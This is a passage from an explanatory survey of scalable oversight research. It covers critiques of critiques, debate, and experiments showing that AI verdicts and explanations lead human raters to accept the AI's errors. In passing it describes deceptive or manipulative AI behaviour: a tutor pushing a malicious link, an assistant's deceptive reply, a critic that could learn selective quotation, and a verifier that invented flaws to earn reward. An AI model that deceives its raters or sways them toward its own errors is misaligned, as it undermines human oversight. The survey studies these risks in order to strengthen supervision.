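In an appendix, Saunders and colleagues use complexity theory, which classifies problems by the computing resources needed to solve them, to explain why critiques of critiques might extend what people can supervise. Following Irving and colleagues, they compare a person to a computer with limited time and a model to one with unlimited computing power. They ask which problems the limited computer can solve with help from the unlimited one.

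In the formulas below, a is an answer, c is a critique, and d is a critique of that critique. ∃ means "there is", ∀ means "for every", and φ is a yes-or-no check by the rater.

| What people provide | What training aims for | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | An imitation of what people write | None |
| Judgments of answers | An answer that passes the rater's check | ∃a φ(a) |
| Judgments of critiques | An answer with no critique that the rater finds valid | ∃a ∀c φ(a, c) |
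| Judgments of critiques of critiques | An answer for which every critique has a rebuttal that the rater accepts | ∃a ∀c ∃d φ(a, c, d) |

By checking a model's answers, people can teach it to solve problems that are hard for them but easy to check. If they write the answers themselves, the model can learn only what they can already do. Leike and colleagues give the example of finding a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once. Finding one can be very hard, but anyone can follow a proposed route and see whether it works. Most computer scientists believe that there is no fast way to solve some problems like this, though nobody has proved it.

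When a critic reviews an answer, the rater has to check only the critique, not the whole answer. A second critic can then check that critique. For example, if the first critic falsely objects that the Harwick summary made up the £2.1 million repair cost, the second can quote the engineer who gave that figure. In theory, each extra level of critique lets raters judge harder problems while their own task remains a short check.

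The analogy assumes that this last check is always correct, but the 2022 raters often disagreed about which of two critiques was better. It also assumes that the critic finds a valid critique whenever one exists, but the 2022 model seemed to detect flaws it could not state.

Adding levels of critique also helps only if the chain ends in something the rater can check. Saunders and colleagues give an example where it may not. Judging a proposal for solving climate change may require answers to economic questions, and judging those answers may require predicting the effects of climate change.

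### A test of two-step debate

In the simplest form of debate, one model gives an answer, another gives a critique, and the judge accepts the answer unless the critique is helpful. Saunders and colleagues asked whether this would provide a better training signal than ordinary ratings. They used the critiqueability score as a proxy for a direct rating of the answer, and the helpfulness score of the best critique as a proxy for the outcome of the debate. They did not train a model on either signal.

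The test used the pairs of honest and misleading summaries described earlier, on which the critiqueability score did better no matter how many critiques the model sampled. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that simple two-step debate would work worse than RLHF on this task.

They gave several reasons not to generalise. Larger models might do better, as might scoring critiques by severity rather than helpfulness. The task may also have been too easy for debate to show its value, because the raters' mistakes may have come from occasional carelessness. For example, if each rater has a 40% chance of overlooking a missing deadline, most will still notice it, and a model trained on enough ratings can learn that the omission is a flaw. If every rater overlooks it for the same reason, more ratings will not help, but a critique might.

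Saunders and colleagues proposed testing debate on logical puzzles of the form ∃a ∀c φ(a, c), where a program can easily check one objection but cannot easily show that no valid objection exists. They also thought recursive reward modelling might be easier to start with than debate. A person who sees several critiques can ignore the bad ones, while this form of debate depends on a reliable helpfulness score.

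### Chains of human judgments

*Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing* (Wen, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people find critiques of critiques easier to write than critiques. (These are not the Wen and colleagues who studied RLHF.) The researchers recruited 32 graduates, most of whom had worked full-time as data annotators, and gave them multiple-choice exam questions.

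Two people each answered a question and explained their reasoning. A third person read and assessed both answers, then chose an answer of their own. Wen and colleagues call this response a critique, so a critique here is a new attempt at the question by someone who has seen earlier ones. At the second level, another person read the two answers and two critiques of them, then chose an answer. Everyone could read the source text. The exams have official answers, so the experiment measured accuracy directly.

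Each of the five tasks had 64 questions. Two tasks tested reading, one with English passages of 400 to 450 words from a university exam that few of the participants had passed, and the other with Chinese passages from the national college entrance exam:

| Reading task and level | Accuracy | Accuracy of a vote with equal effort | Minutes | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, answer | 49.1% | 55.8% | 18.4 | 3.07 |
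| English, critique | 58.1% | 60.8% | 17.0 | 3.25 |
| English, second-level critique | 60.9% | 60.9% | 15.8 | 3.52 |
| Chinese, answer | 71.6% | 79.7% | 17.8 | 3.82 |
| Chinese, critique | 78.6% | 84.4% | 13.9 | 4.03 |
| Chinese, second-level critique | 84.4% | 84.4% | 10.3 | 4.08 |

People at higher levels were more accurate, faster and more confident. But a second-level critique requires five pieces of work: two answers, two critiques and the second-level critique itself. Wen and colleagues therefore compared it with majority votes that took about the same effort, either among five separate answers or among three critiques of the same two answers. On both reading tasks, the second-level critique did no better than the vote among three critiques. It did better in mathematics, at 90.6% against 86.6%. Averaged over all five tasks, it led by about 1.6 percentage points.

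The case for the first level, a single critique, is stronger. It takes three pieces of work (two answers and the critique comparing them), yet across the five tasks it was right 76% of the time on average, the same as a vote among five answers. Comparing two explained answers therefore seems more useful than collecting more votes.

The team added a third level for English reading and mathematics. In English, accuracy rose to 67.2%, from about 63% for votes among critiques at either lower level. The difference is two or three questions out of 64, and an accuracy of 65% on 64 questions has a standard error of about 6 points.

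#### Easier judgments or more information

A second control, called naive voting, only counted the answers and critiques that a person had received and added no new judgment. Second-level critics beat this count by 4.7 points in English and 7.0 in Chinese, so they must have contributed something. But because they had also read the passage, part of the gain may have come simply from adding another reader.

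One of the paper's examples shows how hard it is to separate the possible causes. Two people had to choose the option that did not reflect the value of passing on traditional crafts. One chose the option about farm tools. The other chose the option about medical pottery and quoted the passage, which mentions pottery only for everyday food and living. Both critics agreed with the second person. A second-level critic therefore saw the decisive quotation and four earlier judgments, three of which favoured the right answer.

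Wen and colleagues suggest that higher levels of critique move people's attention from details to general principles, and that people are better at comparing things than at judging them in isolation. Their results also fit a simpler explanation, that later judges have more evidence and can see which answer is popular. The drop in time taken at higher levels doesn't show which explanation is right, because agreeing with a majority is quick too.

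The time saved is also small when everyone's work is counted. For a Chinese question, two answers, two critiques and a second-level critique took about 74 minutes, compared with 77 for two answers and three critiques. For an English question, the difference was about one minute.

### When a model writes the chain

In a second experiment, the earlier answers and critiques came from a model, and people judged only the last step. Wen and colleagues chose harder questions on which the models did better than the participants: the last multiple-choice questions of a mathematics exam, and reading questions from an exam for students of English. Two versions of Qwen2.5 wrote the material, one with 7 billion parameters and one with 72 billion. People's accuracy was:

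| What people saw besides the question and any passage | Maths, 7B | Maths, 72B | Reading, 7B | Reading, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 44% | 44% | 34% | 34% |
| Two answers | 53% | 69% | 59% | 67% |
| Also two critiques | 56% | 70% | 67% | 64% |
| Also two critiques of the critiques | 55% | 66% | 64% | 72% |

Most of the improvement came from the model's answers. People who saw only the answers were right on 159 of 256 questions (64 in each cell). The number rose to 165 when they also saw critiques, and was 164 when critiques of those critiques were added. Both changes are small enough to be chance, so the experiment gives no clear evidence that critiques of critiques help people.

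Wen and colleagues emphasise that people were usually more accurate than the model outputs they judged. A stricter test compares people with the model doing the same job, since it could also read two answers and write a critique. In mathematics, people beat the model by 5 to 7 points. In reading, results ranged from people leading by 2 points to the model leading by 4, so on average people added nothing to what the model could do alone. The experiment also had no voting control.

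In a third experiment, models judged their own chains of answers and critiques, without people. Higher levels of critique mostly did little to improve on the original answers. On difficult yes-or-no questions about short passages, one model's accuracy was 31% for answers, 33% for critiques, 30% for second-level critiques and 32% for third-level critiques.

The models also tended to accept whatever the earlier answers agreed on. Qwen2.5 14B's critique chose the correct answer 98% of the time when both answers it was given were correct, and 1% of the time when both were wrong. When one was right and the other wrong, it chose correctly 56% of the time, and Gemma 2 9B did so 42% of the time. Extra levels of critique cannot correct a shared mistake if each critic accepts what the previous ones agreed on.

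### Checking the reasons behind a verdict

Other researchers have used checks on critiques to evaluate or train critics. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) breaks a critique into small units of information and scores it on precision (how much of its content is right) and recall (how much of the expected content it covers). Choosing higher-scoring critiques led to better revisions.

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (2025) addresses invented flaws by checking the critiques themselves. Its critic, called a verifier, reads a mathematical proof, lists problems and gives a score. At first, the verifier was rewarded for matching an expert's score, so it could score a flawed proof correctly, list problems that did not exist, and still earn the full reward. The researchers then trained another model to check whether each reported problem was real and whether the problems justified the score, and used its feedback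 to train the verifier.

*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) gives an idea of how often models reach correct verdicts for wrong reasons. It first scored models only on whether they correctly accepted or rejected a proof, then also required their reasons to agree with experts' notes on where the errors were. Under the stricter test, average accuracy on invalid proofs fell by 12.3 percentage points, and the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, handled only 55.8% of them correctly. Such checks are easier for proofs than for summaries, because experts can often agree on which step of a proof fails.

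A very small pilot in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) tried something similar with research papers. Four people rated a paper based on an AI-written critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, whereas the original conference reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. The four may have agreed more closely because the critique drew attention to facts that everyone should weigh, or because it swayed them all towards the AI's view. One of them, who had also consulted the paper, worried that the critique could be biased. When asked to examine its own critique, the AI rated it 8 and found no faults, but it called one of the human reviews superficial, inaccurate and misguided.

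## Google DeepMind's test of nine forms of help for fact-checkers

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) reports a Google DeepMind test of whether an AI's help informs raters or merely sways them. Raters judged whether single sentences written by an AI were accurate, either unaided or with one of nine forms of help. Some forms showed the AI's evidence and others its conclusions. The experimenters compared the raters' judgments with reference verdicts. Only one form, search results and quotations from web pages without the AI's conclusions, made raters detectably more accurate overall.

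### Checking one sentence at a time

The team took 1,918 sentences from responses that Google's chatbot Gemini (then called Bard) had given to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Raters saw the whole response but judged the accuracy of only one sentence, and could use the web. A sentence with several claims counted as accurate only if every claim was accurate. In the paper's example, a user asks why some lakes are green, and the response explains that phosphorus and nitrogen cause algae to bloom. The sentence to check is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae", which is accurate.

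The ground truth was the majority verdict of three people from a separate group trained in fact-checking. The team recruited the raters for the experiments through the site Prolific and screened them for general competence but not for skill at this task. Nobody had to judge what a response left out, so the experiments cover unsupported and false claims but not omissions.

The assistant was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro, an older model, which the team had trained on human demonstrations to work through five steps:

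1. Split the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. Search the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. Select the most relevant quotations, which must match the search results word for word.
4. Explain whether the quotations support each claim, and give a verdict on it.
5. Give a verdict on the whole sentence.

The team ran the assistant 50 times on every sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left about 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's verdict, and the share of outputs with that verdict became its confidence. For example, if the verdict is "accurate" in 20 of 33 outputs and "inaccurate" in 13, the AI's verdict is "accurate" with a confidence of 20/33, or 0.61. Raters with help saw only the output that a reward model scored highest among those with the most common verdict.

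The assistant and the chatbot both come from the Gemini family, but the assistant's task differs from self-critique as Saunders and colleagues practised it. The assistant looks for new text and can conclude that a sentence is sound, in which case it explains why.

### Leaving the doubtful sentences to people

On its own, the AI gave the right verdict on 87.7% of the sentences. Individual raters without help were right 75.1% of the time. A majority vote among about five raters per sentence raised this to 80.6% (an appendix gives 84.7% for the same raters).

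Jain and colleagues therefore used people only where the AI was unsure. They accepted its verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and otherwise took the raters' majority vote, a method they call confidence-based hybridisation. This sent 280 sentences to people. On those sentences the AI was right 60.5% of the time and the raters 71.3%, so the accuracy of the combination was

87.7 + (280/1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5) ≈ 89.3%

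This is complementarity, in which people and AI together judge more accurately than either alone. The gain over the AI was statistically significant (p = 0.012) but small, because 85% of the verdicts stay the same. The researchers also picked the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the result, which tends to overstate it, although a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) reports that routing by confidence gained only 0.4 points on more varied questions.

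Routing also cannot correct mistakes that the AI makes with confidence. The percentages imply that the AI was wrong on about 236 sentences, including about 111 of the 280. The other 125, more than half of its errors, would never go to a rater. Some of these may actually be errors in the reference labels, which people also produced, but the team checked some of the labels by hand and found them very accurate.

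### Nine versions of the help

In a second wave of experiments, the team tried to make people more accurate on the sentences they received. The assistant's output had fixed parts, so the researchers could show some and hide others: search results (the assistant's queries with links and short extracts), evidence (the quotations it had selected), reasoning, verdicts and confidence. Raters who saw the evidence always saw the search results too. One group saw two full outputs without confidence scores, one with the case for the sentence being accurate and the other with the case against.

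Each rater took part in only one condition. All the assisted raters read warnings that the help could be misleading. On the 280 doubtful sentences, the team compared each assisted group with raters who had no help:

| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Search results and evidence | More accurate | No detectable effect |
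| Evidence and reasoning | More accurate | No detectable effect |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | More accurate | No detectable effect |
| Verdict | More accurate | No detectable effect |
| Verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdicts | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
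| Two opposed cases | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

Individual raters without help were right 67.3% of the time. (One chart's caption gives 69.3%, but only 67.3% fits the paper's breakdown of the results.) Accuracy rose to 73.3% with search results and evidence (p = 0.023). It was 69.8% with evidence, reasoning and verdicts; 68.7% with search results alone; and 64.9% with two opposed cases. None of these three differed significantly from accuracy without help.

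The case for evidence is weaker than its p-value suggests, because the team compared each of the nine forms of help with the same group. If none had any effect and the tests were independent, there would be about a 37% chance (1 − 0.95⁹) that at least one would reach p < 0.05. Evidence also did significantly better than two other forms, the opposed cases and the verdict with confidence, but not the remaining six.

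### When the assistant was wrong

The case for evidence is clearer when the results are split by whether the AI was right. When it was right, evidence raised raters' accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3%. When it was wrong, evidence did not lower their accuracy, which was 64.0% with evidence and 61.5% without.

Raters who also saw the reasoning and verdicts reached 86% when the AI was right. The paper does not print their accuracy when it was wrong, but their overall accuracy of 69.8% implies it:

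(69.8 − 0.605 × 86)/0.395 ≈ 45%

They were therefore about 16 points less accurate on these sentences than people with no help. This is over-reliance, in which raters accept an assistant's wrong judgments and so do worse than they would have alone.

Compared with evidence alone, adding the reasoning and verdicts gained raters about 7 points where the AI was right and cost them about 19 where it was wrong. Which is better depends on the share p of sentences that the AI gets right. Evidence alone wins if

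79.3p + 64(1 − p) > 86p + 45(1 − p)

which holds when p is below about 0.74. On the 280 sentences p was 0.605. On easier sentences the reasoning and verdicts would help more than they hurt, but the AI would soon not need the rater. By the same figures, raters who see them beat the AI's own accuracy only while p is below about 0.76. This assumes that raters respond in the same way to easier sentences, which is a rough approximation. It does fit another of the team's results: using different forms of help at different levels of confidence was no better than using one.

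The line between harmful and harmless help is less sharp than it looks in the table. Showing a verdict with its confidence counted as harmful because its effect on the sentences the AI got wrong was just large enough to be statistically significant. The largest effect that was not significant was almost the same size, and either would lower a rater's accuracy from 61.5% to about 53%. The experiment therefore does not establish that showing a verdict alone is safe, or that showing reasoning is safe as long as the verdicts are hidden.

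Evidence may do less harm because an assistant can find the right passage and then misread it. Jain and colleagues sorted sentences by whether the AI's final verdict was right, so the quotations behind a wrong verdict may often have been the right ones. A rater who sees only the quotations can reach a different conclusion from the AI's.

The opposed cases prevented over-reliance on the AI but also removed the benefit when it was right, and raters may have ignored them. The cases were twice as long as the next longest form of help, and the model had not been trained to argue both sides. Raters could also search the web, unlike the judges in the debates about hidden stories.

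#### Bonuses and time

If over-reliance is a way to save effort, paying people for accuracy should reduce it. The team repeated three conditions with a bonus that doubled the hourly pay of raters who were right at least 80% of the time. On the sentences the AI got wrong, unaided raters' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 67.1% with the bonus. Raters who saw reasoning and verdicts still did significantly worse than unaided raters on these sentences, so the bonus did not remove their over-reliance. When both groups were offered the bonus, raters who saw evidence were right 72.4% of the time, compared with 68.9% for unaided raters, a difference that could be due to chance.

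Every form of help also made raters slower. Raters took longest when they were given only search results, perhaps because they read them more carefully without other help. A developer with a fixed budget would have to compare showing raters evidence with using the same total time for more unaided raters, since taking a majority vote also raises accuracy.

### Raters with more practice

A third wave covered all 1,918 sentences and was open to everyone in the pool, including people from the earlier waves. Many of the raters had done this task or similar ones before. On the 280 doubtful sentences, unaided raters in this wave were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than the earlier raters who had seen evidence.

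Evidence no longer made a detectable difference. Raters who saw the assistant's whole output, including its verdicts and confidence, scored 70.0%, significantly worse than unaided raters (p = 0.004). Showing the reasoning and verdicts without the confidence score had no significant effect.

One possible explanation is that practised raters learn to do what the assistant had been doing for them, which is searching well and picking out the relevant passage. The third wave cannot confirm this, because the team did not give some raters practice and withhold it from others. Raters who come back for more work may also have been better at it from the start.

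With the same threshold of 0.62 and a majority vote among the practised raters, routing gave these results for the whole set:

| Who judged the doubtful sentences | Combined accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI | 87.7% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |
| Raters with evidence, reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| Raters without help | 90.3% |
| Raters with search results and evidence | 90.5% |

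Sending doubtful sentences to people improved on the AI in every version, while the best form of help added only 0.2 points to that.

The study's highest score, 91.3%, came from a separate experiment that used routing to raters who saw evidence. It was two points above the 89.3% from the first wave of unaided raters. However, the experiment was open to people who had taken part before, and unaided raters in the third wave gained one point. Practice could therefore account for about half of the difference.

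Jain and colleagues call complementarity a "moving target" because both people and models improve. The immediate problem for developers is that a tool that does well in a test on newcomers may not help the experienced raters who will use it, or may make their judgments worse.

### Explanations compared with source passages

An earlier experiment compared an AI's conclusions directly with the text behind them. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 crowd workers to judge 20 claims each. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia articles, aiming to fool fact-checkers, and half the claims were true.

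The workers were in five groups of 16. The first had no help, and the second saw ten passages that a search system had retrieved from Wikipedia. The third saw a short explanation in which ChatGPT, working from the same passages, called the claim true or false. The fourth saw both the passages and the explanation. The fifth saw two explanations, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false.

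ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims. Workers' accuracy depended heavily on whether it was:

| Help | ChatGPT's verdict right | ChatGPT's verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Passages | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Passages and explanation | 87% | 43% |

Overall, workers were right 74% of the time with the explanation and 73% with the passages, compared with 59% without help. They were also faster with the explanation, taking 1.0 minute per claim compared with 2.5 with the passages. A developer who looked only at these averages would choose the explanation, even though it made people less accurate than guessing when ChatGPT was wrong.

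The same calculation as before shows why the passages only tied with the explanation here, while evidence did better in Jain and colleagues' second wave. By Si and colleagues' figures, the explanation beats the passages when the AI is right more than about 70% of the time, close to the 74% for the DeepMind assistant. ChatGPT's accuracy was above that level. If it had been right on only 60.5% of claims, as the DeepMind assistant was on its doubtful sentences, the passages would have led by about 69% to 66%.

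Workers who saw both the passages and the explanation did not do significantly better than those who saw only the passages, and they took slightly longer. But with 16 people in a group, the test could detect only large differences. When workers saw only a wrong explanation but still judged the claim correctly, the most common reason (41% of cases) was that the explanation contradicted itself. Relying on such contradictions is an unreliable safeguard, because training on human approval can make a model's arguments more consistent without making them more accurate.

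The explanation that a claim was false is the closest to a critique in this experiment, because ChatGPT had to object whether or not anything was wrong. One true claim was that only one spacecraft had visited Neptune and that the planet had more than 13 moons. ChatGPT objected that more than one spacecraft must have visited because there had been proposals for future missions. It also said that Neptune's 14 moons contradicted the claim of more than 13. A careful reader can reject both objections without looking anything up.

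Another claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in all-time wins. The explanation in favour of the claim cited Wikipedia for the third-place ranking, while the one against it correctly put him fifth. A reader needs the passage to tell which explanation is right, and some workers chose wrongly.

#### Sources and explanations together

Giving people sources may not be enough if they also see the AI's argument. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) had 308 people answer difficult factual questions while seeing a model's answer. When the model was wrong, people agreed with it 78% of the time if the answer appeared alone, 83% if it came with an explanation, 68% if it came with links to sources, and 77% if it came with both. The explanation therefore undid most of the benefit of the sources. People opened a link only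 about a quarter of the time.

*Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) made the evidence easier to reach and found less overreliance on the AI. The 208 participants could open two documents inside the task with a click, and nearly all of them used this option. People accepted 39% of the AI's wrong predictions when they saw an explanation of its verdict and 36% when they did not, a difference that could easily be chance. But only 57% of people who saw the explanation opened every document, compared with 83% of those who did not. All the participants saw the AI's verdict, so the experiment does not test the main feature of DeepMind's evidence condition, which was that raters had no conclusion to follow.

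### Showing the passage instead of the objection

A critique of a summary, which Jain and colleagues did not test, resembles the help that misled their raters most, because it gives a verdict that something is wrong and usually a reason. If raters respond to a false critique as they did to a wrong verdict with reasoning, they will reject correct sentences that they would have accepted on their own.

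An assistant could instead show the relevant passage without saying that anything is wrong, and let the rater find the flaw. For the Harwick summary, it would put the word "unanimously" next to the line "Four of the nine councillors opposed the closure." For the omission, it could put the sentence about swimming lessons next to the words "until March, when the school starts its own building work".

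OpenAI's 2022 study did not test this, because its supporting quotations always came with a critique.

The method doesn't work well for unsupported claims, such as the one about visitor numbers. There is no passage to show, so the assistant would have to state a conclusion after all.

Selective quotation also remains a risk. The DeepMind assistant had learned to look for evidence on both sides of a claim, but a critic rewarded in training for persuading raters could learn to leave out the evidence on one side.

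The choice of format matters more when a developer sends people only the summaries on which the critic is unsure, because the critiques they read will be wrong more often than the critic's overall record suggests. Jain and colleagues therefore argue that researchers should test a form of help on the cases that people will actually receive. In those cases, raters are useful mainly because they sometimes disagree with the AI when it is wrong. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), a team that included Jain, later found in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* that assisted raters corrected fewer of the AI's errors even when their overall accuracy rose.

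## Two 2026 tests of AI assistance across many tasks

Google DeepMind's experiments covered a single task, checking facts sentence by sentence. Rishub Jain, their first author, then directed two larger studies that tested AI help on many kinds of questions. Raters saw suggested answers or partly completed subtasks, not critiques. The results are still relevant to critiques because both studies measured how often assisted raters corrected the AI's mistakes.

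### Suggested answers and delegated subtasks

Xu and colleagues assembled 1,886 questions from nine collections. Some required searching the web, reading a long story or knowing graduate-level science. In three of the collections, people read a transcript and decided whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, answered each question 20 times, and its most common answer counted as the AI's answer. Three to five people from a pool of 420 also answered each question.

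The AI scored 98.3% on one collection, which left too few errors to correct, so the team dropped that collection. They tuned their methods on 40% of the remaining questions and tested them on the other 952. The AI was right on 68.9% of these, and the raters' majority answer was right on 49.9%. Sending some questions to people when the AI was unsure brought the combined accuracy to 69.3%, or about four more correct answers than the AI alone. The team estimated that the study had only about a 5% chance of detecting an effect that small.

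The team tested two forms of help on the questions where the AI was least confident. In the first, people saw the model's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. In the second, called subtask delegation, the model split a question into about nine smaller ones, answered them and asked a person for help where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined everything into a final answer. On 122 test questions, where the AI alone scored 37.7%, the results were:

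| Help | Individual accuracy | Accuracy of a majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.4% | 35.2% |
| Two suggested answers | 38.3% | 38.5% |
| Delegated subtasks | 26.3% | 29.5% |

The suggestions raised individual accuracy by ten points but majority-vote accuracy by only three. Voting added almost seven points when raters had no help and almost nothing when they had seen suggestions. A likely reason is that unaided raters make different mistakes, which a vote can cancel out, while raters who read the same suggestions tend to make the same mistakes. A developer who already collects three verdicts per item would therefore gain much less than ten points from adding suggestions.

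Most of the individual gain came from questions the AI answered correctly. On these, the suggestions raised accuracy from 43.5% to 60.9%. Where the AI was wrong, accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could be due to chance. People still followed the AI's suggestions on these questions 61% of the time.

Delegation failed on all 17 questions about suspicious behaviour. In one transcript, an AI tutor talks about gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. The model divided the task into ten subtasks on topics such as weeds and keeping cats away, but none of them covered the tutor's behaviour, which was the subject of the question. Leike and colleagues had warned in 2018 that assistants can together leave part of an evaluation uncovered.

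### Results on long documents

The task closest to judging a document-based answer was QuALITY, the set of questions about long stories that the debate experiments used. On 180 of its harder questions, the AI was right 80.6% of the time, and the raters' majority answer was right 61.1% of the time. Combining the two was no more accurate than using the AI alone. The researchers encouraged raters to spend no more than ten minutes on a question, which is little time for a story of several thousand words.

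The low-confidence test set had only 16 QuALITY questions, and the AI answered 10 correctly. The majority of raters got 6 right without help, 9 with suggested answers and 10 with delegation. The delegation result is weak evidence about human performance, because the model handled almost all the QuALITY subtasks itself.

The published percentages also imply that unaided majorities corrected two of the AI's six errors, while majorities with suggestions corrected four. This is the opposite of over-reliance, but a difference of two questions is far too small to support a conclusion.

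Xu and colleagues also read the low-confidence cases, including 30 from QuALITY. In 10 of those 30, most raters with help adopted a correct suggestion that most unaided raters had missed. In 7, most raters failed to choose the right answer even though it was one of the two suggestions. The team thinks suggestions help by giving readers something specific to look for in a long text, and that readers reject correct suggestions when they have already formed a strong opinion. A valid critique could help in the same way, but a rater who has already decided that a summary is good might ignore it.

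### Opportunity, risk and the oracle router

Shi and colleagues ran the second study on 3,957 items from eight collections. The tasks included judging statements about different cultures, deciding whether an AI's message was deceptive and deciding whether a household robot should carry out a plan. Three raters judged each item without help, and three judged it with each of two forms of assistance. The 416 raters made 35,613 judgments in all (3,957 items × 3 conditions × 3 raters). The most common answer among the three raters in a condition counted as the committee's answer.

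The study compared these committees with two models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. For Sonnet and the unaided committees, the results divide as follows:

| | Sonnet right | Sonnet wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Committee right | 49.8% | 12.7% |
| Committee wrong | 15.5% | 22.0% |

The 12.7% in the upper right is the opportunity, the share of items on which using the committee's answer would correct the AI's mistake. The 15.5% in the lower left is the risk, the share on which it would replace a right answer with a wrong one. An oracle router is an imaginary system that picks a correct answer whenever either side has one. Its accuracy is the AI's accuracy plus the opportunity:

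65.3% + 12.7% = 78.0%

No real system can do this, because it would need to know which answer was right. Shi and colleagues tested methods, most of them based on confidence, for choosing between people and models. On average, these methods did no better than always using the more accurate of the two.

The opportunity for people to correct errors also depends on the tasks, since there would be fewer errors to correct on tasks where models do better. The team selected collections on which a trial model scored below 70%, and most often rejected a collection because models already did too well on it.

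#### How far the errors overlap

Sonnet and the committees were both wrong on 22% of items. If their mistakes were independent, both would be wrong on about 13% (0.347 × 0.375). Many items were therefore hard for both people and models. Shi and colleagues measured this overlap with a correlation that is 0 when errors are independent and 1 when two judges fail on exactly the same items. It was 0.41 between people and models, and 0.60 between the two models.

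Unaided committees were less accurate than Gemini overall, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors than it did on seven of the eight collections. A rater can therefore add information that a second model lacks. The result also suggests a limit to using a critic from another model family, which may still share more of the writer's mistakes than a person would.

### What the average hides

For the first form of help, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers with a reason for each. The team tried to discourage raters from simply accepting Sonnet's favourite by shuffling the answers and hiding its confidence in them. For the second, Gemini divided the task into subtasks, filled in the answers it was confident about and left the others to the rater. Overall accuracy hardly moved, but accuracy on the items that the model got wrong fell sharply:

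| Committee accuracy | Without help | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet's suggestions, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
| Sonnet's suggestions, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Gemini's subtasks, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Gemini's subtasks, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gains on the other items made up for the losses. Where the model was right, committees became 7.3 points more accurate with Sonnet's suggestions and 11.5 points more accurate with Gemini's subtasks. Sonnet was wrong on 34.7% of items and Gemini on 36.6%, so the overall changes were

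- Sonnet's suggestions: 0.653 × 7.3 − 0.347 × 16.1 ≈ −0.8 points
- Gemini's subtasks: 0.634 × 11.5 − 0.366 × 14.4 ≈ +2.0 points

Despite these small changes, the opportunity fell sharply. With Sonnet's suggestions, it fell from 12.7% to about 7.1% (0.347 × 20.6), which lowered the oracle router's accuracy from 78.0% to 72.4%. With Gemini's subtasks, the oracle router's accuracy fell from 76.6% to about 71.4%, even though the committees had become more accurate.

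Training on the assisted verdicts would therefore reward more of the AI's errors. Some of the corrections lost with assistance concerned safety. Unaided committees correctly judged 89.7% of the unsafe detailed robot plans, compared with 81.2% with suggestions and 84.9% with subtasks.

On the deception task, Shi and colleagues looked at cases where Sonnet's top answer was wrong but another answer on its list was right. Raters who chose from the list picked the right answer only 11% of the time. They could not see which answer was Sonnet's top one, so its explanations may have swayed them.

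In one of these cases, a user asked an AI assistant which statement about eating disorders fitted their demographic group. The assistant's answer, "statistically less likely", presumed that the user was male. When the user then asked about their gender, the assistant said it had no information about it. All three unaided raters recognised the second reply as deceptive. Sonnet listed a reason to call the reply truthful, but also correctly objected that the earlier answer had implied a male user. Two of the three raters who saw Sonnet's list called the reply truthful.

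Gemini's subtasks left people little to do. On the collection about cultures, the model had already filled in 96% of the answers, so raters mostly reviewed its work.

### Limits of the comparison

The experimenters collected data for the three conditions in separate studies, and their records do not show that they assigned raters at random. On the robot task, only 11 people made all the unaided judgments, while 43 worked with subtasks. Some of the differences between conditions may therefore come from who took part.

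The assistants also differed from the comparison models on two collections, where only the comparison models could search the web. One was FACTS, whose questions call for web searches. Sonnet had to suggest answers from memory, and committee accuracy fell by 26.3 points with its suggestions. Despite its name, this set does not test whether an answer is faithful to a supplied document.

FACTS is too small to explain the main result alone. Sonnet's score on the test portion suggests it was wrong on about 56 of the 300 FACTS questions, out of roughly 1,370 errors across the study. Even if the assistance had stopped people from correcting any of those 56 errors, that would account for only about 4 of the 16 points lost. The collection about cultures had the same mismatch and is four times as large, so it could account for more.

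Some reference answers are also debatable. For 800 items, the reference answer was whichever of two replies an earlier participant had preferred, and the new raters did not see the full conversation that preference was based on.

Two data-handling problems nearly changed the findings. In an early version of the analysis, the unaided committees on FACTS had about seven members, while the assisted ones had three. The larger committees were more accurate simply because more people voted, which reversed the apparent effect of help. On the collection about cultures, the software had discarded 25.8% of unaided answers because of their format but almost no answers from raters with subtasks. Correcting this removed most of the subtasks' apparent advantage there.

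The earlier study did not find the same drop in accuracy on items the AI got wrong. One reason may be that Xu and colleagues tested help only on questions where the AI was unsure, and individual raters without help answered only 19.3% of the ones it got wrong correctly, so they had little accuracy to lose. GPT-5-mini could also search the web when it prepared its suggestions. Participants in the study could use AI tools as long as they did not rely on them exclusively, so some "unaided" answers may have had AI help.

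### Would critiques do better?

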